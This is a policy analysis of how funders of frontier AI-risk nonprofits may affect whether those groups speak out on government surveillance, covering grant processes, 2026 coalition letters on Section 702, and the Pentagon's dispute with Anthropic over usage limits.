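The funder's staff knew about the limit on conservative advocacy, but the public learned of it only because someone asked a direct question. A director who is unsure about surveillance can likewise ask a programme officer in writing whether a public position on Section 702 would affect a renewal, and whether the answer comes from the staff or from a particular donor. A clear "no" would remove a reason for silence. If the answer is "yes", the group would know whose limit it is and could look for another donor.

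Directors should also check the date of any statement they rely on. Good Ventures changed its position on two subjects within 16 months, so a group that avoided those subjects in 2026 because of a 2024 statement would be following a rule that no longer applied.

### Donors' fear of retaliation

A donor may avoid a subject because the government could punish the people who fund it. In 2024 Moskovitz mentioned "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work" as an example of a burden he was willing to bear because he believed in the work. He contrasted the political work with insect welfare, where he lacked that belief. The anxiety may have left him less energy for other causes, but he didn't say that it had made him abandon any political subject.

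He also described being blamed for a grantee's politics. In 2019, Good Ventures made a grant to a group that later supported San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for the district attorney, but a public statement explaining this changed few people's minds. A donor with that experience might worry about a grantee's surveillance campaign even if the grant paid only for tests of AI models.

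These comments date from 2024, so they can't show whether federal pressure on nonprofits since 2025 has made donors more cautious. Changes in donors' behaviour would be better evidence, for example if a donor added a ban on advocacy to its grant agreements, started giving anonymously to groups it used to support openly, or dropped grantees that criticised federal agencies. The timing would matter too, because a clause already in a donor's agreements in 2023 can't be a response to events in 2025.

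Coefficient Giving has greatly increased its AI spending and hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work in Washington, so it hasn't withdrawn from policy. Good Ventures' new openness to conservative AI policy could reflect better proposals, a wish to influence a Republican government, or a wish to avoid that government's hostility. Even if a grantee knew which reason was right, it couldn't predict from that how the funder would react to a campaign against the government's surveillance powers.

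## Finding funders who will pay for work on surveillance

A frontier-risk group that doesn't want to rely on Coefficient Giving for its surveillance work can ask other funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists privacy among its interests, though so far it has mostly funded work on other subjects. A coalition of large foundations supports groups that work on AI, but its money has mostly gone to civil liberties groups and others outside the frontier-risk field. People who have grown rich from AI companies may soon give more than either.

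### How the Freedom and Fairness Tracks work

In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, added two tracks to its grant round, one for freedom and one for fairness. The fund's *Freedom and Fairness Tracks* explains that some values are hard to represent through bipartisan consensus because their champions are mostly on the left or mostly on the right. The fund wanted people who believe in each value to evaluate the applications.

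The fund considers people free when they can pursue their goals "without fear of arbitrary interference from those holding the reins of power". It warns that AI makes it easier to control others. The Freedom Track's objectives for 2026 include protecting individual liberties such as privacy. A project on how agencies use AI to search data they buy would fit that objective, even if the applicant couldn't show that the purchases might lead to a catastrophe.

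The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how the evaluators divide the money. In 2025, six evaluators worked on the Main Track and three on each of the other two tracks. Each evaluator estimates how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Suppose one evaluator thinks the first $100,000 for a surveillance project would do more good than anything else, but a second $100,000 would do less good than more tests of AI models. The software gives the surveillance project $100,000 of that evaluator's share and then moves on to the tests. Tallinn similarly estimates how useful it is to follow each evaluator, and his estimates largely determine the size of each share. He can also adjust the final amounts.

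One enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded, which helps proposals on unusual subjects. The process may also make grantees less afraid of offending their donor. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), a guide by a writer who has evaluated applications for the fund, explains that Tallinn created the fund largely to avoid making donation decisions himself. Evaluators also change from round to round, so a group that criticises Section 702 can't know who will judge its next application, although Tallinn still makes the final decision.

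The Survival and Flourishing Fund normally evaluates an application only after it has received a Speculation Grant, a quicker grant approved by someone whom Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers has chosen. The fund reports that over 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one. That figure covers only applications that reached the evaluators, so it isn't a success rate for all applicants.

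Speculation Grants suit surveillance work because most arrive within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months. The current court approval for Section 702 collection expires on 17 March 2027. A group that applied in December 2026 couldn't expect money from a full round before then, but it might get a Speculation Grant in time. Among the groups recommended for funding in 2025, these grants ranged from $10,000 to $520,000.

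### Where the money went in 2025

The fund recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025. Freedom Track evaluators recommended $13.99 million of this, up from about $3.4 million in 2024 and far more than the $2 million to $4 million the fund had expected. Evaluators could support any eligible application and often chose ones from outside their own track, so the increase doesn't show that the fund had become more interested in freedom. The total mainly reflects how far Tallinn was willing to follow the judgement of the three evaluators.

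Applicants could flag their applications for either track, both or neither. Applications flagged for freedom alone received $1.11 million, and those flagged for both freedom and fairness received $10.71 million, for a total of $11.82 million. So at least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track evaluators' money went to applicants who hadn't flagged freedom.

These five groups received the most from Freedom Track evaluators:

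| Recipient | From Freedom Track evaluators | From all evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $1,561,000 | $1,607,000 |
| Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) | $1,002,000 | $1,014,000 |
| RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $749,000 | $1,022,000 |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $689,000 | $706,000 |
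| AI Policy Institute | $584,000 | $1,635,000 |

Part of the fund's support for MIRI, which warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, was a matching pledge of $1,392,000. MIRI had to raise the same amount from other donors to collect the full pledge. The fund uses these pledges partly to make grantees less dependent on a few donors.

None of the recipients appears to work mainly on surveillance. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorted the 89 recipients by subject after a brief look at their websites. It put about $29.4 million, or 86 percent of the money, under AI and $2.6 million under biosecurity. The rest went to causes such as longevity and forecasting, and the post had no category for civil liberties. A group that studied AI surveillance would have been counted under AI, so the totals alone don't show whether one was funded. However,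 no recipient's name suggests that surveillance is its main subject.

The recipients whose work comes closest to surveillance work on AI and political power. The Effective Institutions Project, whose plans include work on concentration of power, received $378,000, nearly all of it recommended by Freedom Track evaluators. Forethought, which has studied how leaders could use AI to stage a coup, received $103,000, but Freedom Track evaluators recommended only $6,000 of that. They recommended nothing for the AI & Democracy Foundation, which received $195,000 on the recommendation of Fairness Track evaluators.

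The recipients could still have spent some of the money on surveillance, because every grant was for general support of an organisation or one of its projects. Two recipients, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000) and Encode ($516,000), can lobby without a cap. The fund lists Tallinn as the source of both grants. If he paid as an individual, tax law would have allowed either group to spend its whole grant on fighting H.R. 8035.

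### Why surveillance groups are missing

The evaluators may have believed that AI threatens freedom mainly by threatening human survival, or few civil liberties groups may have applied.

Mowshowitz, one of the three Freedom Track evaluators in 2025, was "primarily focused" on groups helping to ensure AI doesn't kill everyone, and placed the highest value on groups that influence the AI policies of governments and leading companies. Someone with these views could sincerely see a grant to MIRI as a grant for freedom. That could explain why MIRI received a large sum and Forethought a small one, although Forethought may have needed less money. Mowshowitz's account also doesn't cover the other two evaluators, one of whom is anonymous.

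It is harder to tell how many civil liberties groups applied, because the fund's announcement lists only successful applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) provides indirect evidence, because it shows where an extra $5 million or $15 million would have gone, based on the evaluators' estimates. With $15 million more, the largest additions would have been $1.21 million for METR, which tests AI models, and $950,000 for SecureBio, which works on biosecurity. The list again contains no group known mainly for surveillance work. A surveillance application that narrowly missed out would probably have appeared there. Either no such group applied, or the evaluators ranked it far down.

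The fund's description of the tracks may discourage privacy groups from applying. In it, the fund calls AI an extinction-level threat and presents freedom partly as a way to reduce future risks to humanity. A lawyer who fights wiretap cases could reasonably conclude that the money is meant for someone else. A critic could check this by asking EFF, the ACLU and CDT whether they have ever applied.

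The evaluators' priorities are the better supported explanation, but the two could reinforce each other. If privacy groups see only AI risk groups among the grantees, they have little reason to apply, and the evaluators then have few surveillance projects to choose from.

Applications on unfamiliar subjects were at a greater disadvantage in the 2026 round. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reports that evaluators had over 200 applications even after the initial filter. The fund expects each evaluator to spend about 30 hours, which is less than nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than that and still felt very short of time. Another evaluator, in *SFF is very suboptimal*, called the process slow and bad for both applicants and evaluators, but rated the funding decisions as moderately good. An evaluator may be able to judge another model-testing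 project from a familiar group in nine minutes, but that isn't enough time to learn what a surveillance court does, so an applicant should explain it in a few sentences.

For 2026 the fund again budgeted $2 million to $4 million for the Freedom Track, and it scheduled the main recommendations for September. For finding surveillance work in those results, the recipients' names and the amount for applications flagged only for freedom are more useful than the total recommended by Freedom Track evaluators, which was a poor guide in 2025. The fund also set up separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, partly to reach kinds of organisations it hadn't funded before. None is for civil liberties, so a surveillance project still has to compete with AI risk groups in the main round.

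The fund is also an uncertain source of salaries. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, its rounds distributed about $42 million in 2023, $24 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. Because past funding doesn't guarantee a new grant, a group that hires a surveillance lawyer with one year's money should plan for the possibility that next year's evaluators won't care about the subject.

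### Foundations with other priorities

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, another AI risk group, offered up to $4 million for projects to reduce AI-driven concentration of power. A study of how officials could use purchased data against their opponents would fit that call, while a campaign about the rules for searching Section 702 data would be a less obvious match.

Foundations outside the AI safety field have promised more money. In October 2025 ten of them launched Humanity AI, a coalition that plans to spend $500 million over five years. The Omidyar Network (2025), which co-chairs it with the MacArthur Foundation, said the coalition would give people beyond Silicon Valley a stake in the future of AI. The Ford Foundation is also a member.

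If the coalition spends evenly, it will give away about $100 million a year, almost three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. Only part of that could go to work on surveillance. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* reports that each member must fund at least one of five areas, which are democracy, education, the arts, work and personal security. Surveillance could fit under democracy or personal security, but a member could meet the requirement by funding only schools.

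At least one of the coalition's first grants went to a group that fights surveillance. In 2026 the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* listed $500,000 for CDT to advance civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age. CDT joined the ACLU in the March 2026 court filing about agencies' purchases of personal data, so it would probably work on the data broker loophole even without the grant. The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, also received $500,000 for work on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government.

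The MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI by and for People* includes a larger grant, $2 million for AI Now to expand its work on national security and AI. That work could cover surveillance, but it could also cover weapons or military contracts, and the foundation's short description doesn't mention surveillance.

Neither CDT nor AI Now is a frontier-risk group. The Partnership on AI, which also received a Humanity AI grant, is closer to the AI companies because its members include industry as well as universities and civil society groups. But its purpose is much broader than preventing a catastrophe.

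A frontier-risk group might have a better chance with the Humanity AI coalition's open calls. The Omidyar Network said the coalition would launch a $10 million call in summer 2026 to find more organisations to support. Applicants would need to make a different case from the one that works with Coefficient Giving, because Humanity AI's members would be more likely to ask how a study of phone locations could help people whom agencies are tracking now.

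A frontier-risk group could also work with a privacy group that already has foundation money, such as CDT. CDT could supply the legal knowledge and the contacts in Congress, while the frontier-risk group tested how easily current models match anonymous location data to names. If the money came from Ford or MacArthur, they couldn't earmark any of it for lobbying because they are private foundations, but they could pay for the tests and for a court brief that used the results.

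### New money from AI companies

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and the Associated Press reported that the first day's trading valued it at about $1.75 trillion. Its founders and staff hold shares they can donate or sell to fund their giving. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars. A pledge to give money away doesn't commit it to a particular cause, so these pledges aren't yet evidence of support for surveillance work.

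Anthropic's employees might be interested in funding this work, since they have probably heard more about surveillance than most donors because of the company's lawsuit against the Department of War. The company itself gave $20 million to Public First Action, which shows that it will pay for political advocacy on AI. But a group that accepted money from Anthropic's founders to campaign against government surveillance could be accused of acting for the company in its dispute with the department. The group would need to disclose the money and would benefit from having other donors.

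Much of the new money may also pass through existing funders. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the future growth of Coefficient Giving's support for the field to AI companies' stock market listings. If new donors follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations, groups will have more money available but few more people who might approve an unusual proposal. The adviser to major donors who compared Coefficient Giving to a monopsony put the potential windfall at $37 billion or more, and expected it to create fewer than fifteen funders that could rival the largest ones. Even a few new funders could matter to a surveillance project if they decide independently what to fund.

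Mowshowitz expects new donors to do badly by default. Many are busy and have no experience of grantmaking, and Mowshowitz predicts that they will favour safe choices, rely on cautious intermediaries that make similar mistakes, and often wait a long time before giving. If that is right, a surveillance project from a group known for testing models will look risky to them.

Mowshowitz noted in 2025 that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic might soon have a lot of money to give and would gain access to donor-advised funds. Many sponsors of these funds refuse to support 501(c)(4) organisations, which can lobby without a cap, so money given this way is likely to benefit charities more than those organisations.

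Lightcone Commons, a platform that Lightcone Infrastructure launched in 2026, could make it easier for a donor with unusual interests to act alone. It uses a version of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method but is open to anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year. Donors can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or choose recipients directly. Mowshowitz expected the first round to distribute about $20 million. He has a financial interest in the platform's success, since evaluators receive 2 percent of the money donors allocate through them.

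When two donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want to fund a $200,000 surveillance project, the first pays $150,000 and the second $50,000. The platform doesn't require evaluators to consider every application, so a surveillance proposal could go unread if no evaluator knows the subject. But a donor who cares about surveillance could bring in a privacy lawyer as an evaluator, who could recommend groups that hadn't applied.

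## What frontier-risk groups said about surveillance in 2026

At least four frontier-risk groups took a public position on one or both of two disputes over government surveillance in 2026. In one, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance. In the other, Congress fought over whether to renew Section 702. Some groups defended Anthropic, some asked Congress to investigate, and some opposed renewing Section 702 unless Congress changed it. A group could take any of these positions without agreeing with the others.

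### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The company's usage policy barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and kill targets without a human decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes." In late February he gave Anthropic a few days to agree, as Common Cause (2026) and two other groups told Congress in a letter. If Anthropic refused, the department might label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that a foreign adversary could exploit. The department might also use an emergency law to make it adapt its model.

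The words "all lawful purposes" mattered because the government can lawfully buy Americans' data. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* cites a New York Times report that the department's chief technology officer asked Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, including their locations and web browsing. A contract that allowed every lawful use would have allowed this analysis, so the contract dispute was partly about the data broker loophole.

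Anthropic's position was narrower than that of most privacy groups. It objected to mass domestic surveillance but supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence, which is the official purpose of Section 702. A person could defend the company's limits and still want Congress to renew Section 702 unchanged. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was "deeply disturbed" by reports of the Pentagon's demands, according to Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash*. Sledge reports that in November Warner was pushing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress sat.

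Anthropic refused the terms. On 27 February President Trump announced that the government would cancel the contract, and on 5 March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk.

### How groups responded to the Pentagon

The Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety nonprofit, wrote to Congress on 26 February, before the deadline, together with Common Cause, a government watchdog, and Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian student group. They asked the leaders of five committees to make Hegseth testify and to obtain documents from the department and four AI companies. They also wanted the department to report regularly on the AI it uses in classified systems. They didn't ask Congress to pass or reject any surveillance bill, so most of their requests probably weren't lobbying, although a permanent reporting requirement might need legislation.

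The Future of Life Institute responded a day later with *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026). Tegmark, the institute's founder and chair, praised Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing domestic mass surveillance. But he wanted legislators to write the limits into law so that people's rights wouldn't depend on a company's internal policy.

The praise for OpenAI soon looked premature. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department and then amended it, saying the new wording prohibited domestic surveillance. Sceptics replied that the wording was vague enough to permit it. The episode supports Tegmark's argument for a law, because the public could not enforce either company's terms.

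Americans for Responsible Innovation criticized the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk on the day it was made. Rocco's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes the group's vice president of policy, Morgan Plummer, who objected to punishing American companies "for building safeguards into their technology" and warned that the decision could discourage innovation. The press release mentioned domestic surveillance only to explain the contract dispute, and someone with no objection to mass surveillance could have agreed with all of Plummer's criticism.

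Two of the group's leaders also signed a letter that went further. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) reproduces the letter and lists its 35 signers, who included retired admirals, a former CIA director and the heads of several nonprofits. The signers called the designation a misuse of a power meant for foreign threats and urged Congress to pass clear rules on how the government may use AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

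It is harder to tell whether Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) endorsed the letter. Asterisks mark three signers who signed only as individuals. Brad Carson, ARI's president, has no asterisk, which suggests that his title was not included only to identify him. Plummer is listed under a former government job, with no mention of ARI. ARI's press release then described both as members of a group of former defence and intelligence officials. Carson's signature is reasonable evidence of ARI's view, but weaker than ARI's own name would be.

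Hegseth had announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence work. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety said that this threat, his broadest, exceeded his department's authority. The newsletter took no position on surveillance law. In the same issue, the Center also criticised Anthropic for dropping a promise never to release catastrophically harmful AI.

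### The court cases and the briefs

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts under two statutes, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March and ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for speech protected by the First Amendment, denied the company a fair process, and acted arbitrarily. Gellis and Masnick (2026) quote the decision at length in *supply chain risk*.

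Much of the evidence came from the officials. Hegseth had publicly attacked Anthropic's "corporate virtue-signaling", and officials announced the punishment on social media before starting the formal process. Shortly before calling Anthropic a security risk, Hegseth had raised the possibility of using the emergency law, which implied that the military needed the company's technology. Lin permanently blocked the measures but accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

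A D.C. Circuit appeals panel ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in September. Jones (2026), in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute*, reports that the majority found a factual basis for the designation. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused to revise a contract term, not because of anything the company said.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, Anthropic has won under one statute and lost under the other.

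If the panel's reasoning stands, officials may be able to penalise a contractor that refuses to help with surveillance, provided they act on the refusal and not on the contractor's public criticism. This could affect nonprofits that test AI models under government contracts. A charity that only writes to Congress has no contract term to refuse, so the ruling poses less risk to it.

Many outside groups filed briefs. The ACLU and CDT argued that existing law doesn't protect people from AI surveillance. The libertarian Cato Institute, the free speech group FIRE and two other organisations joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). Scientists at OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) quotes their view that nobody should use today's best AI systems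 for mass surveillance of Americans. In October, former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported a rehearing, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

Four human rights and technology groups filed a brief that criticised both sides. A lawyer from one of them, Tech Justice Law, objected that Anthropic's limits would permit mass surveillance of non-citizens living in the United States, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights, another of the four. Groups could therefore oppose surveillance in the case without supporting the company's limits.

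A web search found no brief from a frontier-risk group, though it may have missed filings on the court docket. Briefs aren't lobbying, so the lobbying cap wouldn't explain a decision not to file one, but the cost of lawyers might.

### The letter from 133 groups

On 19 March, two weeks after the Pentagon's designation, 133 groups wrote to the leaders of Congress about Section 702. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, organised the letter with the Project On Government Oversight, according to its *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress to Oppose*. A day earlier, the FBI's director had admitted that the bureau buys location data from brokers.

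Demand Progress' *Artificial Intelligence, Mass Surveillance, and Reform of Section 702 of FISA* (2026), which lists the groups that signed it, urged Congress not to renew Section 702 unless it first required agencies to get a court order before buying sensitive data about people in the United States. The groups tied this demand to the Anthropic case, warning that the Pentagon was "a mere contract dispute away" from applying AI to the data it buys.

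Three frontier-risk groups signed, all as organisations: the Future of Life Institute, the Alliance for Secure AI, and Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws. They made up about 2 percent of the signatories. The others included civil liberties groups such as the ACLU and the Brennan Center, the teachers' union AFT, the libertarian Libertas Institute, and dozens of Asian American, consumer, peace and environmental groups. The AI Now Institute and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which work on AI but are not mainly concerned with catastrophes, also signed.

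Many privacy groups want the FBI to need a warrant before it searches Section 702 data for an American's messages, but the signatories didn't ask for this. The Future of Life Institute's signature therefore shows that it opposed a renewal that left the data broker loophole open, but not what it thinks of the FBI's searches.

Signing probably carried little risk with the general public. In a poll that Demand Progress released, only 12 percent of voters wanted Congress to renew the law without reforms, while 37 percent wanted significant reforms first and 37 percent didn't want it renewed at all. Demand Progress was campaigning for reform, so its poll may overstate support for reform, but the margin is large. The poll doesn't measure how donors and members of Congress, who are much smaller audiences, would react.

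### How Section 702 lapsed

On 5 June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against moving forward an extension of the FISA surveillance program, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Seven Republicans joined the Democrats, and a key objection among them was that agencies could use the law to spy on Americans without a warrant. On 11 June the House rejected a short-term extension by 218 votes to 198, with 19 Republicans against it and seven Democrats in favour, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026). The law lapsed the next day.

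Privacy was only part of the reason for the House vote. Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a federal housing official, as acting director of national intelligence, and even Democrats who strongly supported Section 702 refused to extend it while Pulte was due to take over. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, compared giving Pulte this power to putting "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old". The vote doesn't prove that a majority wanted a warrant requirement, and no one can credit it to the March letter, let alone to the three frontier-risk groups that signed it.

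Collection has continued since the lapse, but Himes pointed out that no court had tested whether the surveillance court's March approval was enough to authorize it once the statute expired. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the committee, worried that phone and internet companies would lose their protection from liability for handing over messages.

### What has happened since June

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which hadn't signed the March letter, joined the Section 702 debate within a week of the lapse. On 18 June, it and 13 other groups wrote to the House Judiciary and Intelligence committees. They asked Congress to require a warrant before agencies search Americans' communications and to close the data broker loophole (Consumer Federation of America, 2026). They also sent a similar letter to the Senate, which Rocco announced for the group in *Civil Society Groups Urge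 Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*.

The group then backed the Government Surveillance Reform Act, though it would accept the same reforms in another bill. In its article, the group argues that weaker safeguards have already failed. The FBI searched Section 702 data for Americans 3.4 million times in 2021. In 2020 it ran 141 searches on activists arrested while protesting the murder of George Floyd, with no reason to expect that the database held anything about them. Congress tightened the rules in 2024, but the Justice Department soon found the FBI using a filter that got around them. The New York Times later reported a new tool that did the same thing. If searches made this way aren't subject to the rules, they may also be missing from the official counts.

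Between March and the summer, the group moved from defending a company's safeguards to supporting a particular surveillance law. Anthropic's chief executive made a similar move in June by proposing to close the data broker loophole. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A bad few weeks for mass surveillance* listed this proposal among several developments that favoured reform. Another was Trump's decision to delay a hearing for Jay Clayton, the nominee to replace Pulte. That delay held up a renewal.

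In August a coalition that included EPIC (2026), a privacy research centre, wrote to congressional leaders, again asking them to close both loopholes. EFF and its allies sent their letter about the defence bill in November.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections. Baratta reports that Himes is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee next year but would prefer to renew the law before then. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator who has long fought for a warrant requirement, opposes a renewal this year without major reforms. He told Sledge that he had never felt so close to winning them. Congress had not renewed the law by 20 November, so a frontier-risk group that missed the March and June letters still has time to take a position.

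### Ten groups compared

In the table, "no statement found" means a search turned up nothing, but the group may still have made a statement. "Not checked" means nobody has searched. The last column covers only the March and June letters and the one bill endorsement, so a group that appears on neither letter may still have signed a letter in August or November. PauseAI and ControlAI campaign to restrict development of the most powerful AI models.

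| Group | Legal form | Main funder or known support | Pentagon dispute | Section 702 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance for Secure AI | Not checked | Not checked | Asked Congress to investigate | Signed in March |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4) with a charity arm | $3 million from Good Ventures; main funder not checked | Opposed the designation; president signed the 5 March letter | Signed in June; backed a reform bill |
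| Center for AI Safety | Charity | No funder gave half of its 2024 revenue | Questioned the Pentagon's authority in its newsletter | On neither letter; other statements not checked |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Survival and Flourishing Fund support; main funder not checked | Not checked | On neither letter; other statements not checked |
| Encode AI | 501(c)(4) | Survival and Flourishing Fund and Future of Life Institute support; main funder not checked | No statement found | Signed in March |
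| Future of Life Institute | Charity with a separate 501(c)(4) | Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift | Backed Anthropic's limits and asked for a law | Signed in March |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Not checked | Survival and Flourishing Fund support; main funder not checked | Not checked | On neither letter; other statements not checked |
| METR, PauseAI and ControlAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | On neither letter; other statements not checked |

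The groups that signed either of the two Section 702 letters did so in their own names. In the Pentagon dispute, their commitment as organisations varied more. The Alliance for Secure AI's chief executive signed on the group's behalf, the Future of Life Institute published its chair's statement as its own, and Americans for Responsible Innovation combined an official statement with its leaders' signatures. Counting only organisational signatures would miss part of what these groups said about the Pentagon, though not of what they said in the Section 702 letters.

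### Whether legal form or funding predicts who spoke

The table gives the legal form of five groups whose names can be checked against both Section 702 letters. Two of the three 501(c)(4) organisations signed one of the letters, as did one of the two charities. The 501(c)(4)s' slightly higher rate could easily be due to chance. If legal form made no difference and any three of the five groups were equally likely to sign, at least two of the signers would be 501(c)(4)s in seven of the ten possible combinations.

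Even if all three 501(c)(4)s had signed and neither charity had, that would have proved little. The probability of that split happening by chance is 1 in 10, and researchers usually want 1 in 20 or less. The five groups' decisions also aren't entirely separate, since the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund share a name and a website.

The longer list of signatories better shows what the law permits, because the Future of Life Institute and the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, both signed as charities. A charity that didn't sign the letter therefore can't say that its legal form made signing impossible.

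The groups don't divide neatly by funder either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported Encode AI, which signed the March letter, as well as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which signed neither letter.

Americans for Responsible Innovation received money from Good Ventures and still opposed government surveillance, going further on Section 702 than any other group in the table. But Good Ventures made its grant before 2026, so the group's later endorsement of a bill doesn't show what the funder thought of it. The group may also have had enough other donors by then not to worry about Good Ventures' reaction.

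The Future of Life Institute fits the theory that financial independence makes it easier to speak, because it has its own fortune and took a position in both disputes. But it also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, the other issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, so it might have spoken up just as quickly with a different donor.

The kind of work a group does may matter more than its legal form or funder. All four groups that signed a Section 702 letter try to influence policy, and coalition letters are routine for such groups. METR, by contrast, mainly tests models. However, the Action Fund lobbies, PauseAI and ControlAI campaign, and none of these three signed either letter. A search for their own statements on surveillance might still change this conclusion.

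A better test would start from a list of groups drawn up without looking at who had signed, such as the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for grants in 2025. A researcher would keep those that work on catastrophic AI risk in the United States and record each one's legal form, largest funder and number of policy staff before checking the letters. Suppose that 60 percent of 501(c)(4)s and 30 percent of charities were inclined to sign. The researcher would need about 42 of each for a four in five chance of detecting that difference. The field may not have that many 501(c)(4)s, in which case even a complete count could miss a large effect.

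## Judging whether a group is silent because of its funders

Critics have accused AI safety donors of steering AI policy since at least 2022. They usually say that donors' money makes politicians worry about future catastrophes and neglect the harm that AI does now. A narrower charge would be that a particular group stays silent about surveillance because its funder wants it to, or because it fears losing a grant. Evidence for the broad charge doesn't establish the narrow one, because a donor could get a whole field to focus on catastrophic risk without caring what any grantee says about Section 702.

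Journalists, AI ethics researchers, a government watchdog and conservative outlets have made versions of the broad charge. No clear example of the narrow charge has turned up, though nobody has searched thoroughly.

### Politico's investigation

The best known version appeared in Politico in October 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created. Four senators working on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, and other current and former fellows worked at the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security.

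Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that attention to extinction would steer legislators away from problems AI already causes, including bias, misinformation and weaker personal privacy. Her mention of privacy is as close as the article comes to surveillance. She was describing what Congress might neglect and didn't suggest that nonprofits were afraid to raise privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that Congress would deal with AI only once before losing interest. If so, time spent on extinction would leave less for privacy.

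Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that it funded many AI policy groups that didn't share its worries about catastrophe. Horizon's director said the fellowship had no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. But in an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity, so the document suggests a preference but doesn't prove that applicants had to hold particular beliefs.

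RAND, a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, said its rules prevented funders from influencing its conclusions. Even if they do, a funder can influence which questions a think tank studies. Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million of that money for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", so RAND could follow its rules and still produce more work on that subject than on wiretaps.

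RAND also argued that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. The March 2026 letter on Section 702 gives this some support. Three frontier-risk groups signed it, and the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, helped organise it. In 2023 an official at the watchdog had told Bordelon that Horizon's fellowships created a conflict of interest.

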